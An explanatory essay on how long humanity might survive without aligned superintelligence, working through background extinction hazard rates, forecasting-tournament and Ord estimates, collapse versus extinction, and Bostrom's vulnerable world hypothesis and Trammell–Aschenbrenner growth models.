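# How Long Humanity Can Last Without Aligned AI, and How Fast a Powerful AI Could Act

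## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It does not exist yet. Many researchers who expect it worry that it could kill everyone unless it is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend and does not work against human interests. Each year that developers wait to build it gives researchers more time to make it safer, but also leaves the world exposed for another year to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have helped to prevent. How long to wait depends on how quickly safety improves and how dangerous waiting is. It also depends on how fast a powerful AI could change the world beyond repair, because that speed determines whether anyone could correct a mistake after deployment.

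In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe to get it soon.

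### Two readings of "without aligned AI"

People use "without aligned AI" to describe two different worlds. In one, nobody builds superintelligence, perhaps because governments ban it or the technology stalls. Humanity still faces its other dangers. Some of these involve AI, since a terrorist could use a weaker system to design a pathogen, but no machine exists that could overpower everyone.

In the other scenario, AI keeps improving and nobody learns to align it. AI itself is then the largest danger, and humanity's remaining time depends mostly on when somebody builds the fatal system and how fast it acts.

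In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill us all. Adler points out in a review that their central argument presupposes that somebody builds superintelligence, and that if progress tapers off before then, superintelligence will not kill anyone. So a reader could accept the whole argument and still not know how long humanity would last under the global ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

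Most published estimates of humanity's prospects mix the two readings. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, a total over all causes, with most of the risk coming from AI. Spreading that total evenly over a hundred years gives a yearly risk that is too high for a world that never builds superintelligence. It also misrepresents the risk for a world that builds an unaligned one, because most of the danger would come at once, at an unknown date.

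The background hazard, written λ (lambda), is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than the deployment of superintelligence. It distinguishes the readings of the question.

### Existential catastrophe, extinction and recoverable collapse

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described two kinds that leave survivors: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime takes global power and nobody can ever escape it. In a recoverable collapse, by contrast, civilisation breaks down, perhaps with an enormous death toll, but the survivors eventually rebuild.

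The world wars show why the terms must stay separate. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists them with the Black Death and smallpox as tragedies that did not determine the long-term fate of the species. If an analyst counted both wars as events of the kind that λ measures, two in a century would give a rate of 2% a year, and humanity would have only about one chance in seven of lasting another hundred years. The 2% rate might indicate how often great wars break out, but it is not a useful estimate of extinction risk.

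How much forecasters disagree also depends on the outcome they are judging. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, subject experts gave higher chances of both catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) did. The gap was wider for extinction, where the experts' forecasts were nearly ten times as high. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* suggests this may be because the groups disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of a nuclear conflict.

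Kemp (2023), writing mainly about climate change, objects that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessing catastrophic risk. The objection is reasonable, because nobody living through a collapse could tell whether it was permanent, and because recoverable disasters can make an unrecoverable one more likely. Ord told Fitch that climate change probably matters more as a strain on international cooperation than as a direct threat to human survival, and he guessed that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk. A model of timing still needs to distinguish recoverable collapses from existential catastrophes, because only a recoverable collapse leaves people another attempt at aligning AI.

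### The hazard rate

A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use hazard rates to build life tables, and Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, tried the same approach on the human species. In his simplest model, disasters strike at a steady average rate and each has a fixed chance of killing everyone, so the hazard rate is the disaster rate multiplied by that chance. If a worldwide disaster came every fifty years on average, and one in twenty killed everyone, the hazard rate would be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1% a year.

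With a constant hazard λ, the chance of surviving for t years is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

At a hazard rate λ of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90.5% chance of surviving a century. The half-life, the time after which the chance of survival has fallen to 50%, is ln 2 / λ, or 693 years. The mean survival time is 1/λ, or 1,000 years. The values in the table below are illustrations, not estimates of the real hazard. The last column gives the risk from waiting ten years.

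| Hazard per year | Chance of surviving a century | Half-life | Mean survival time | Chance of catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 6,931 years | 10,000 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 693 years | 1,000 years | 1.0% |
| 1% | 36.8% | 69 years | 100 years | 9.5% |

At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity has a mean survival time of 1,000 years, but only a 37% chance of lasting that long and a 9.5% chance of being gone within the first century. It also has a 5% chance of lasting past year 3,000, and these few very long survivals pull the mean well above the half-life. Sandberg notes that under a constant hazard the expected remaining lifetime never changes, so a civilisation that had already survived 500 years would still have a mean of 1,000 years ahead of it.

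The mean survival time is more misleading when the hazard is uncertain, as it is here. Suppose someone thinks hazards of 0.01% and 1% a year are equally likely. The mean is then 5,050 years, the average of 10,000 and 100, and nearly all of it comes from the more optimistic guess. Yet the chance of survival drops to one half after only about 340 years.

The arithmetic works for individuals too. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at roughly 0.07% a year, and Bostrom calculates that someone who kept that death rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 years. (Half of such people would be dead before year 1,000.)

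Sandberg drew only qualitative conclusions from his curves, because he did not think anyone knew enough to make a sensible mortality table for humanity. A constant hazard is also a simplification. New weapons could raise the hazard and better institutions could lower it, and either would change the shape of the curve.

### State risk and transition risk

State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are the usual example. If we had no way to deflect them, a large one would be more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Transition risk comes from moving into a new condition, and it does not generally grow with the length of the transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Taking time to make a better map would help.

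The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses the term "step risk" in chapter 14. Ord calls step risk "transition risk" in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. Here the transition risk r is the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe, and λ measures the state risk of going without superintelligence.

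On a survival curve, state risk is the steady decline and transition risk a sudden drop. If developers wait t years and then deploy, and if success removes the background hazard, humanity's overall chance of coming through is

e^(−λt) × (1 − r),

with r taking whatever value it has reached by then. Suppose superintelligence were ready in 2026 with a transition risk of 20%, and developers held it back until 2040. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the fourteen years carry a 1.4% chance of catastrophe, and the delay pays for itself if safety work brings the transition risk below about 18.9%. At 1% a year the same wait carries a 13% chance of catastrophe, and safety work would have to bring the transition risk below 8%. The case for patience therefore leans heavily on λ.

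The clause "if success removes the background hazard" also matters a lot. Sandberg concluded that we should want a risky transition early if it reduces state risk and coming early would not make it more dangerous. If a transition would leave state risk unchanged, we may want to put it off indefinitely. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce state risk a great deal, for example by helping to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Someone who doubts this has much less reason to deploy one at any date.

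A technology can bring both a transition and a lasting danger. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but it left a danger that rises and falls with international politics. Superintelligence might do something similar if several rival systems remained in competition afterwards. Bostrom also concedes that deployment could be gradual and spread over many systems, with no identifiable moment of launch. He uses a single launch date because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, and he thinks the main considerations carry over to more complicated cases. That seems reasonable for a gradual rollout, but less so for a transition that leaves a permanent new hazard.

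### The patient and the species

Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to a decision about bypass surgery for a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it works the patient can expect many healthy years. The patient might also wait for a more skilful surgeon, which would mean living with the disease for longer. In the terms above, the disease is a state risk, the operation is a transition risk, and the better surgeon represents what further safety research might provide. Opponents of building superintelligence sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead, but Bostrom rejects that comparison because a person can stay safe by declining to play, and humanity has no such option.

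The comparison shows well that refusal has a downside, but it fits individuals better than it fits the species. Bostrom's patient will die soon without treatment, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades, mostly from ageing and disease. But ageing does not kill species, and with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity resembles a fairly healthy person whose doctor proposes a dangerous operation to prevent something that may be centuries off. Bostrom's patient also consents to the surgery, whereas whoever deploys superintelligence takes the risk for everybody.

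Whether the individual or the species is the right patient depends on who counts morally. The impersonal view counts all possible future people, including those who will exist only if we survive. Ord leans towards this view, and told Fitch that future people count no less than we do. On this view, an existential catastrophe prevents every later generation from existing, so even a small cut in the transition risk can justify a long delay. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Their ordinary deaths weigh heavily against waiting. Bostrom puts the toll at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay exposes the species to a risk of about 1%, but most people now in their eighties would die before the delay ended. However, *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's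 book, includes the observation that people who hold the person-affecting view should become cautious again once other technologies offer them a reasonable chance of a very long life, because they would then have far more to lose in a catastrophe.

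## How likely a fatal catastrophe is each year without advanced AI

Humans have never gone extinct, so nobody can estimate the yearly hazard by counting past cases. Fossils give a firm upper limit on the yearly hazard from natural dangers. Dangers that people have created probably account for most of λ, but the only estimates for these are judgements and forecasts, which differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

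### Natural causes

Asteroids, supervolcanoes and plagues have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the natural extinction rate could be from how long humans have survived. It assumes that the risk is the same every year, and treats a rate as implausible if it would have made surviving this long very unlikely.

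*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 14,000 (about 0.007%), the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the three researchers conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year (about 0.001%), the chance would be one in ten, which gives a tighter but less secure bound. If the count starts two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the one-in-ten bound drops to 1 in 870,000 a year (about 0.0001%). The method doesn't require a list of hazards, and it covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of, because humans have survived those for just as long.

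Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that a long survival record is evidence of a low extinction rate, even though only a species that has survived long enough to develop science can date its own fossils. A species that survived a high extinction rate by luck would usually have a short record. Suppose the rate were 1 in 1,000 a year, and science depended on a chance step that took a million years on average. Nearly all such species would die before the step occurred. In the few that succeeded, it would typically have occurred after about 1,000 years, so their scientists would find a much shorter history than ours have found. In this model, correcting for the bias raises the strictest bound by a factor of about 1.2, and the one-in-ten bound by less than a factor of two.

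The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every species that survives long enough to ask about its extinction risk would then find a survival record of about that length, however high the risk was. The researchers find this implausible because cultural change involves so much chance. They point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This suggests that science could also have developed earlier, but the evidence is weak because dating fossils requires far more knowledge than making art. Other species offer a better check, because their extinctions had little bearing on whether we would exist to study them. The highest mammal rate that the researchers cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about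 1 in 560,000 a year, which is well below the bound.

The evidence on particular hazards is consistent with this. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* includes the estimate that supervolcanoes are 100 times as likely as asteroids and comets combined to cause a civilisation-threatening catastrophe in the next century. Yet humans survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago.

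The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk. Modern conditions can make a natural event worse, for example if air travel spreads a new disease or a government mistakes a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. The bound also covers only extinction. People 100,000 years ago had no industrial civilisation, so their survival doesn't show how often natural events might permanently ruin one.

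Even so, natural causes can contribute very little to λ. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater, and give the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a rough illustration. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 0.03%, more than four times their most cautious bound on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and most of the disagreement about λ is over assumptions like it.

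### Ord's estimates for this century

Ord's estimate of existential risk over the coming century, one in six, is the best-known attempt to add up all the causes. He assigns one in ten to unaligned AI, one in thirty to engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each to nuclear war and climate change. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) covers his less familiar estimates: one in a thousand for other environmental damage, one in thirty for unforeseen human-made risks, and one in fifty for a mixed group that includes dystopias, nanotechnology and radical scientific experiments.

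All of these figures are judgements. Ord says they are right only to an order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA suspects this is still too precise, because estimates of existential risk may be uncertain by more than one order of magnitude even after years of thought.

To turn a chance per century into a yearly hazard, one solves the survival formula for λ:

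λ = −ln(1 − P) / 100,

where P is the chance of catastrophe within the century. One in six gives 0.18% a year. Taking out AI requires a further step. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving everything (5/6) is the chance of surviving AI (9/10) multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. The chance of surviving the rest is therefore 0.926, which leaves a risk of about 7.4% per century, or 0.08% a year.

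The estimate depends only modestly on the independence assumption. If AI and the other dangers tended to occur in the same badly run worlds, the remaining risk would be somewhat higher than 7.4%. It could not be lower than 6.7%, the figure that simple subtraction gives. It is also somewhat unclear which risks to remove. MichaelA notes that Ord never states exactly what "unaligned AI" covers, and that it might include the misuse of obedient systems or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. Some of those dangers would exist even without superintelligence, so they belong in λ.

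About half of the 0.08% a year that Ord assigns to non-AI hazards comes from dangers that he either cannot name or groups under a broad heading, and most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics. Without the "unforeseen" and "other" entries, the total falls to roughly 3.6% per century, or 0.04% a year. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only about 0.3% per century. *Critical review of The Precipice* reassesses Ord's case and disputes his figures for pandemics as well as for AI.

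Ord has since updated his views on the main risks in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, though he didn't issue a new table. He says the existential risk from climate change has fallen, because the worst emissions path now looks unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of estimates for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. He thinks nuclear risk has risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major arms treaty between the US and Russia was due to expire in early 2026, and funding for work on arms control had collapsed. On pandemics, he notes that laboratories produced Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but that governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic.

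He says he did not originally rate nuclear war higher because, at current arsenal sizes, he knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. Larger arsenals might change that.

### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts between June and October 2022. Some of the experts specialised in a particular danger and others in existential risk generally. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other people's forecasts, partly because they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction.

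The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify as a catastrophe, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests killed huge numbers of people over decades.

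These totals include AI, to which the superforecasters gave 0.38% and the experts 3%. Removing AI as for Ord, and spreading the remaining risk over the 78 years to 2100, leaves a hazard of about 0.008% a year for the superforecasters and 0.04% for the experts. These figures are rough because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

The superforecasters' figures for particular dangers are lower still. They gave nuclear extinction 0.074% and extinction from an engineered pathogen 0.01%, which together come to about 0.001% a year. As with Ord, much of their total falls outside the dangers they had to forecast by name. For engineered pandemics, Ord's one in thirty implies a yearly rate more than 250 times theirs. He counts unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

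Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither of the two groups had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so a general tendency to worry may explain some of the variation.

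Both groups' estimates may be unreliable. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The wording of the questions could also matter. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee thought this effect was probably weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested them for it.

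In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, using short-range questions that now had answers (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*). Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups also expected green hydrogen and carbon capture to advance faster than they did.

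The scores can't be used to decide whose estimate of λ to believe, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with a person's forecasts of extinction. Forecasting benchmark scores two years ahead may be a different skill from judging events that have never happened. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that data in general can inform these estimates but are mostly unreliable for the extreme events that matter.

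### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

The low figures rest mainly on the argument that killing everybody is very hard. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly article, a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit and left any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

An EA Forum post, *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, makes an extreme version of this argument. It puts the known risks of extinction over the next hundred years below 0.01% if nobody builds human-level AI. That limit is about one in a million a year, a hundredth of the lowest hazard in the table below. The post argues that humanity could recover from a single woman in a bunker with enough food and a supply of sperm. It also argues that a pandemic that infects only humans would die out with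 its victims, after which people could leave their bunkers, and that a nuclear winter would end within a century or so.

One surviving woman would not be enough to repopulate the world. A commenter cites Lewis Dartnell, author of a book on rebuilding civilisation, who says that a few hundred people living in one place should have enough genetic variety to do so. (Genetic evidence suggests that New Zealand's Māori descend from about seventy founding women.) But Dartnell adds that such a small group probably couldn't sustain reliable farming and would fall back into hunting and gathering, which is hard to escape. Even at 2% growth a year, it would take eight centuries to regain the population of the Industrial Revolution. So a catastrophe that left a few hundred survivors might still be existential, even if humanity avoided extinction.

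The post's writer would not put the risk from unknown causes above 10%, which is about 0.1% a year when spread over a century. That limit is high enough that even a sceptic about every known danger could accept a λ higher than the one implied by Ord's non-AI figures.

Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, examines the same argument much more carefully. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as power, industrial farming and government, fail together for more than six months. She then asks whether extinction would follow within about a generation:

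- If half of humanity died and buildings, roads and climate were unharmed, she thinks extinction exceedingly unlikely.
- If 90% died, with heavy damage to infrastructure and a severe change in climate such as a nuclear winter, she thinks it very unlikely. About 800 million people would survive the initial disaster.
- If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people, she still thinks it fairly unlikely, though she is less sure.

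In her view extinction becomes more likely than not only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people remain.

Rodriguez argues that the food and usable goods left by the dead would keep a smaller population alive for between one and ten years, and that survivors could use that time to learn to farm and fish. Many would already know how, since between one and two billion people live by subsistence farming. As evidence against her view, she considers the Franklin expedition, whose hundred-odd men were fit and well supplied but died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there.

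Extinction is also less likely if there are many groups of survivors far apart. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 the chance is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. But Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups so large would each face a 99% chance of dying out.

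This arithmetic assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others', which she acknowledges is a weakness. If there is even a 1% chance that some shared cause kills all 800 groups at once, the total risk rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 100. Her analysis also covers only direct extinction, leaving out a second disaster striking a weakened world, permanent stagnation, and a dystopia with no escape, so her results alone are not enough to determine λ.

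### Engineered pandemics as the hard case

Sceptics who doubt that a catastrophe would kill everyone have a stronger case for nuclear war than for engineered pandemics. The effects of a nuclear war would vary by region, with the Southern Hemisphere probably suffering less, and the cold would eventually lift. An engineered pathogen can spread from one group of survivors to the next, and its designer may have intended it to.

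Isolation still helps. A disease that needs human hosts cannot easily reach an island that has cut off all contact, and a pathogen that kills quickly tends to run out of people to infect. But Rodriguez notes that if groups avoid each other for fear of disease, each may stay too small to last. This is one of her two main doubts about her most severe case, which already includes the use of biological weapons.

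An agent that did not depend on human hosts would be worse. One example, raised in the comments on the sceptical post, is mirror biology, the idea of building organisms from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such organisms. The post's writer agreed that this was the greatest biological risk he knew of, but thought the danger low because serious people were already working to prevent it. If a harmful agent persisted in soil or animals, a stocked bunker would only delay exposure, because in Rodriguez's account survivors live on stored food for at most a decade and then have to go outside and farm.

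This does not establish Ord's one in thirty, because someone would have to be able to make such an agent, release it intentionally or accidentally, and overcome whatever defences existed by then. Ord is enthusiastic about some of those defences, such as air filtration and sequencing that could detect a new pathogen before anyone knew to look for it. The survival argument holds up well for every familiar disaster, but it leaves an unknown, probably small chance that an unfamiliar one reaches everybody. For this reason, it seems reasonable to put the risk from engineered pandemics well above the superforecasters' 0.01% by 2100, but the evidence does not establish how far above.

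### Whether current AI raises the hazard

AI systems like today's could raise λ even if nobody builds superintelligence. Ord argues that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but AI that makes biology easier increases the number of people who could, and so raises the chance that one of them wants to.

The best figures come from a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 46 specialists in biosecurity or laboratory biology forecast the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic. Their median forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they assumed that language models had reached certain levels on tests of biological skill. They did not expect models to reach those levels before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that some models had already reached some of them. When the experts also assumed strong safeguards, including mandatory screening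 of orders for synthetic DNA, their forecasts fell back to nearly 0.3%.

How much a fivefold rise in human-caused epidemics would increase λ depends on what fraction of them would kill everyone. If it were one in a thousand, the extra epidemics would add 0.0012% a year, which is well within the uncertainty. If it were one in a hundred, they would add 0.012% a year, more than the superforecasters' estimate of the entire non-AI hazard.

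Forecasts of this kind also assume that knowledge from a model makes people more capable in a laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a small reason for caution. Its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in the database of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and understood little of the result. A chatbot could at least explain the terms. The survey's experts had to estimate how much that sort of help would matter without any record of AI-assisted attacks to learn from.

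Ord attributes the rise in nuclear risk to war, lapsing treaties and lost funding, and none of it to AI.

### Low, middle and high hazards

The three constant hazards used earlier to illustrate survival times, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% a year, also cover most of this disagreement.

Few people defend the highest value. Tripling Ord's entire non-AI risk, the most that his stated margin allows, gives only about 0.25% a year. Figures near 1% usually describe something less severe than extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten, for example, forecasters on Metaculus in 2023 put the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 38%. That is about 0.6% a year, but it includes the risk from AI, and nine-tenths of humanity could survive such a disaster.

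| Yearly hazard (λ) | Who would defend it | What they would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | The tournament's superforecasters, whose non-AI forecasts come to about 0.008% | Some people survive almost any disaster and eventually rebuild. Strict sceptics about the known dangers would go lower still, if they also dismissed unknown ones. |
| 0.1% | Ord, at about 0.08%. The tournament's experts, at about 0.04%, fall between this row and the one above. | Engineered pandemics, or dangers nobody has foreseen, have a real chance of killing everyone or ending civilisation for good. |
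| 1% | None of the forecasters above, but perhaps someone who expects very destructive biotechnology to spread quickly | Defences fail to keep up with new weapons, or most collapses of civilisation turn out to be permanent. |

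## Whether the danger lasts or passes

Forecasts of the risk this century are not enough to estimate how long humanity will survive, because the risk may change afterwards. It could stay constant, rise as technology gives more people the means of mass destruction, or be high now and fall once people learn to control those means. The table shows humanity's chance of survival in each case if the risk starts at 0.1% a year.

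| Yearly hazard | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every century | 87% | 1% | Almost zero | Zero |
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | Zero |
| Halves every century | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The three cases give similar results after one century but very different ones after five. Under a constant hazard, however small, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Lasting survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. The starting level matters too. A hazard that began at 1% a year and halved every century would leave only a 24% chance of lasting survival.

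### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known argument that the hazard could rise. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

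Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

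He describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1: a technology makes mass destruction so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation. In "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first survives almost unharmed, so each side fears waiting.
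- Type-2b: a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the total is devastating. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive that emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated people would miss. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that turns the whole Earth into an exotic form of matter.

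Physicists consider the strangelet disaster extraordinarily unlikely, but their calculations could be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sets the threshold for "devastation" well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true while λ stayed low. But the recovery might not last. In the worst version of "easy nukes", society breaks down until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and generate electricity. A civilisation that kept repeating this cycle might never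 regain its potential.

The hypothesis also doesn't imply that the hazard rises steadily. A new defence can close a vulnerability. If every decade of research had the same chance of producing a black ball, the hazard would be roughly constant. It would rise only if inventions came faster or if later ones were more dangerous. The hazard may rise in biology, where Ord worries that AI will increase the number of people who could make a pandemic.

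### The price of Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He expects little from restricting technology in general, because it would require ending invention almost everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint makes more sense to him. Governments could discourage cheaper ways of enriching uranium while funding better monitoring of disease outbreaks. This would give the world more time but would not solve the problem if attack remained easier than defence.

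Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the danger from easily available weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing person or thousands. If the number required were equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten, halving the number of willing people would prevent disaster in only about one case in thirteen.

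The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload recordings to the cloud. AI flags suspicious activity to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output, and the savings from lower crime might exceed the cost. Such a system could stop individuals, but preventing governments from attacking each other would require an authority able to restrain even the most powerful states.

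The political harm could be enormous. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology took over a world government, no rival state would remain to show that a better system was possible. That outcome is close to Ord's "world in chains", so a remedy for one existential risk could create another. Bostrom acknowledges these dangers and takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh them.

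He doubts that governments could safely wait for a black ball to appear before acting, because the warning might last only hours or days and building the surveillance system would take years. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He suggests that states could build the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leave most of it unused, but a future government could still use it to oppress people.

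### The time of perils

The more hopeful view is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils". The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase in his book *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) for the stage at which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. In his account, only civilisations that set limits on their technology survive. Ord and the philosopher Derek Parfit have stressed how much would depend on the present if this view were true.

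Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord agrees. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may yet acquire prudence, patience and self-discipline. This could happen, but the comparison gives no reason to expect it. Biology and parenting normally bring a child to maturity, but no similar process guides a civilisation.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, offer an economic reason. In their simplest model, the hazard δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The total hazard over all future time is then

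∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and each level's contribution to the cumulative hazard is its annual hazard multiplied by the years spent there. Doubling the speed of advance halves each contribution. If the dangerous levels take 200 years to cross at a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 18%, and doubling the speed cuts it to 9.5%. If the hazard never falls fast enough for lasting survival, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration does no harm in the long run. To show why stopping does harm, the two researchers imagine returning the world to 1924 again and again. Each replay would bring back the nuclear standoffs of the past century, and eventually one would end in disaster.

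This model leaves open whether the hazard will fall. Their second model lets society pay for safety. Consumption is C = Ax, where x is the fraction of the highest possible consumption that society chooses to enjoy, and the hazard is

δ = kA^α x^β,

where k is a positive constant, β is greater than both α and 1, and α is above zero. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays fixed, while a lower x reduces it. Replacing x with C/A gives δ = kC^β A^(α−β). Because β is greater than α, a society that held its consumption steady as technology improved would see its hazard fall. With α = 1 and β = 2, every doubling of technology would halve the hazard.

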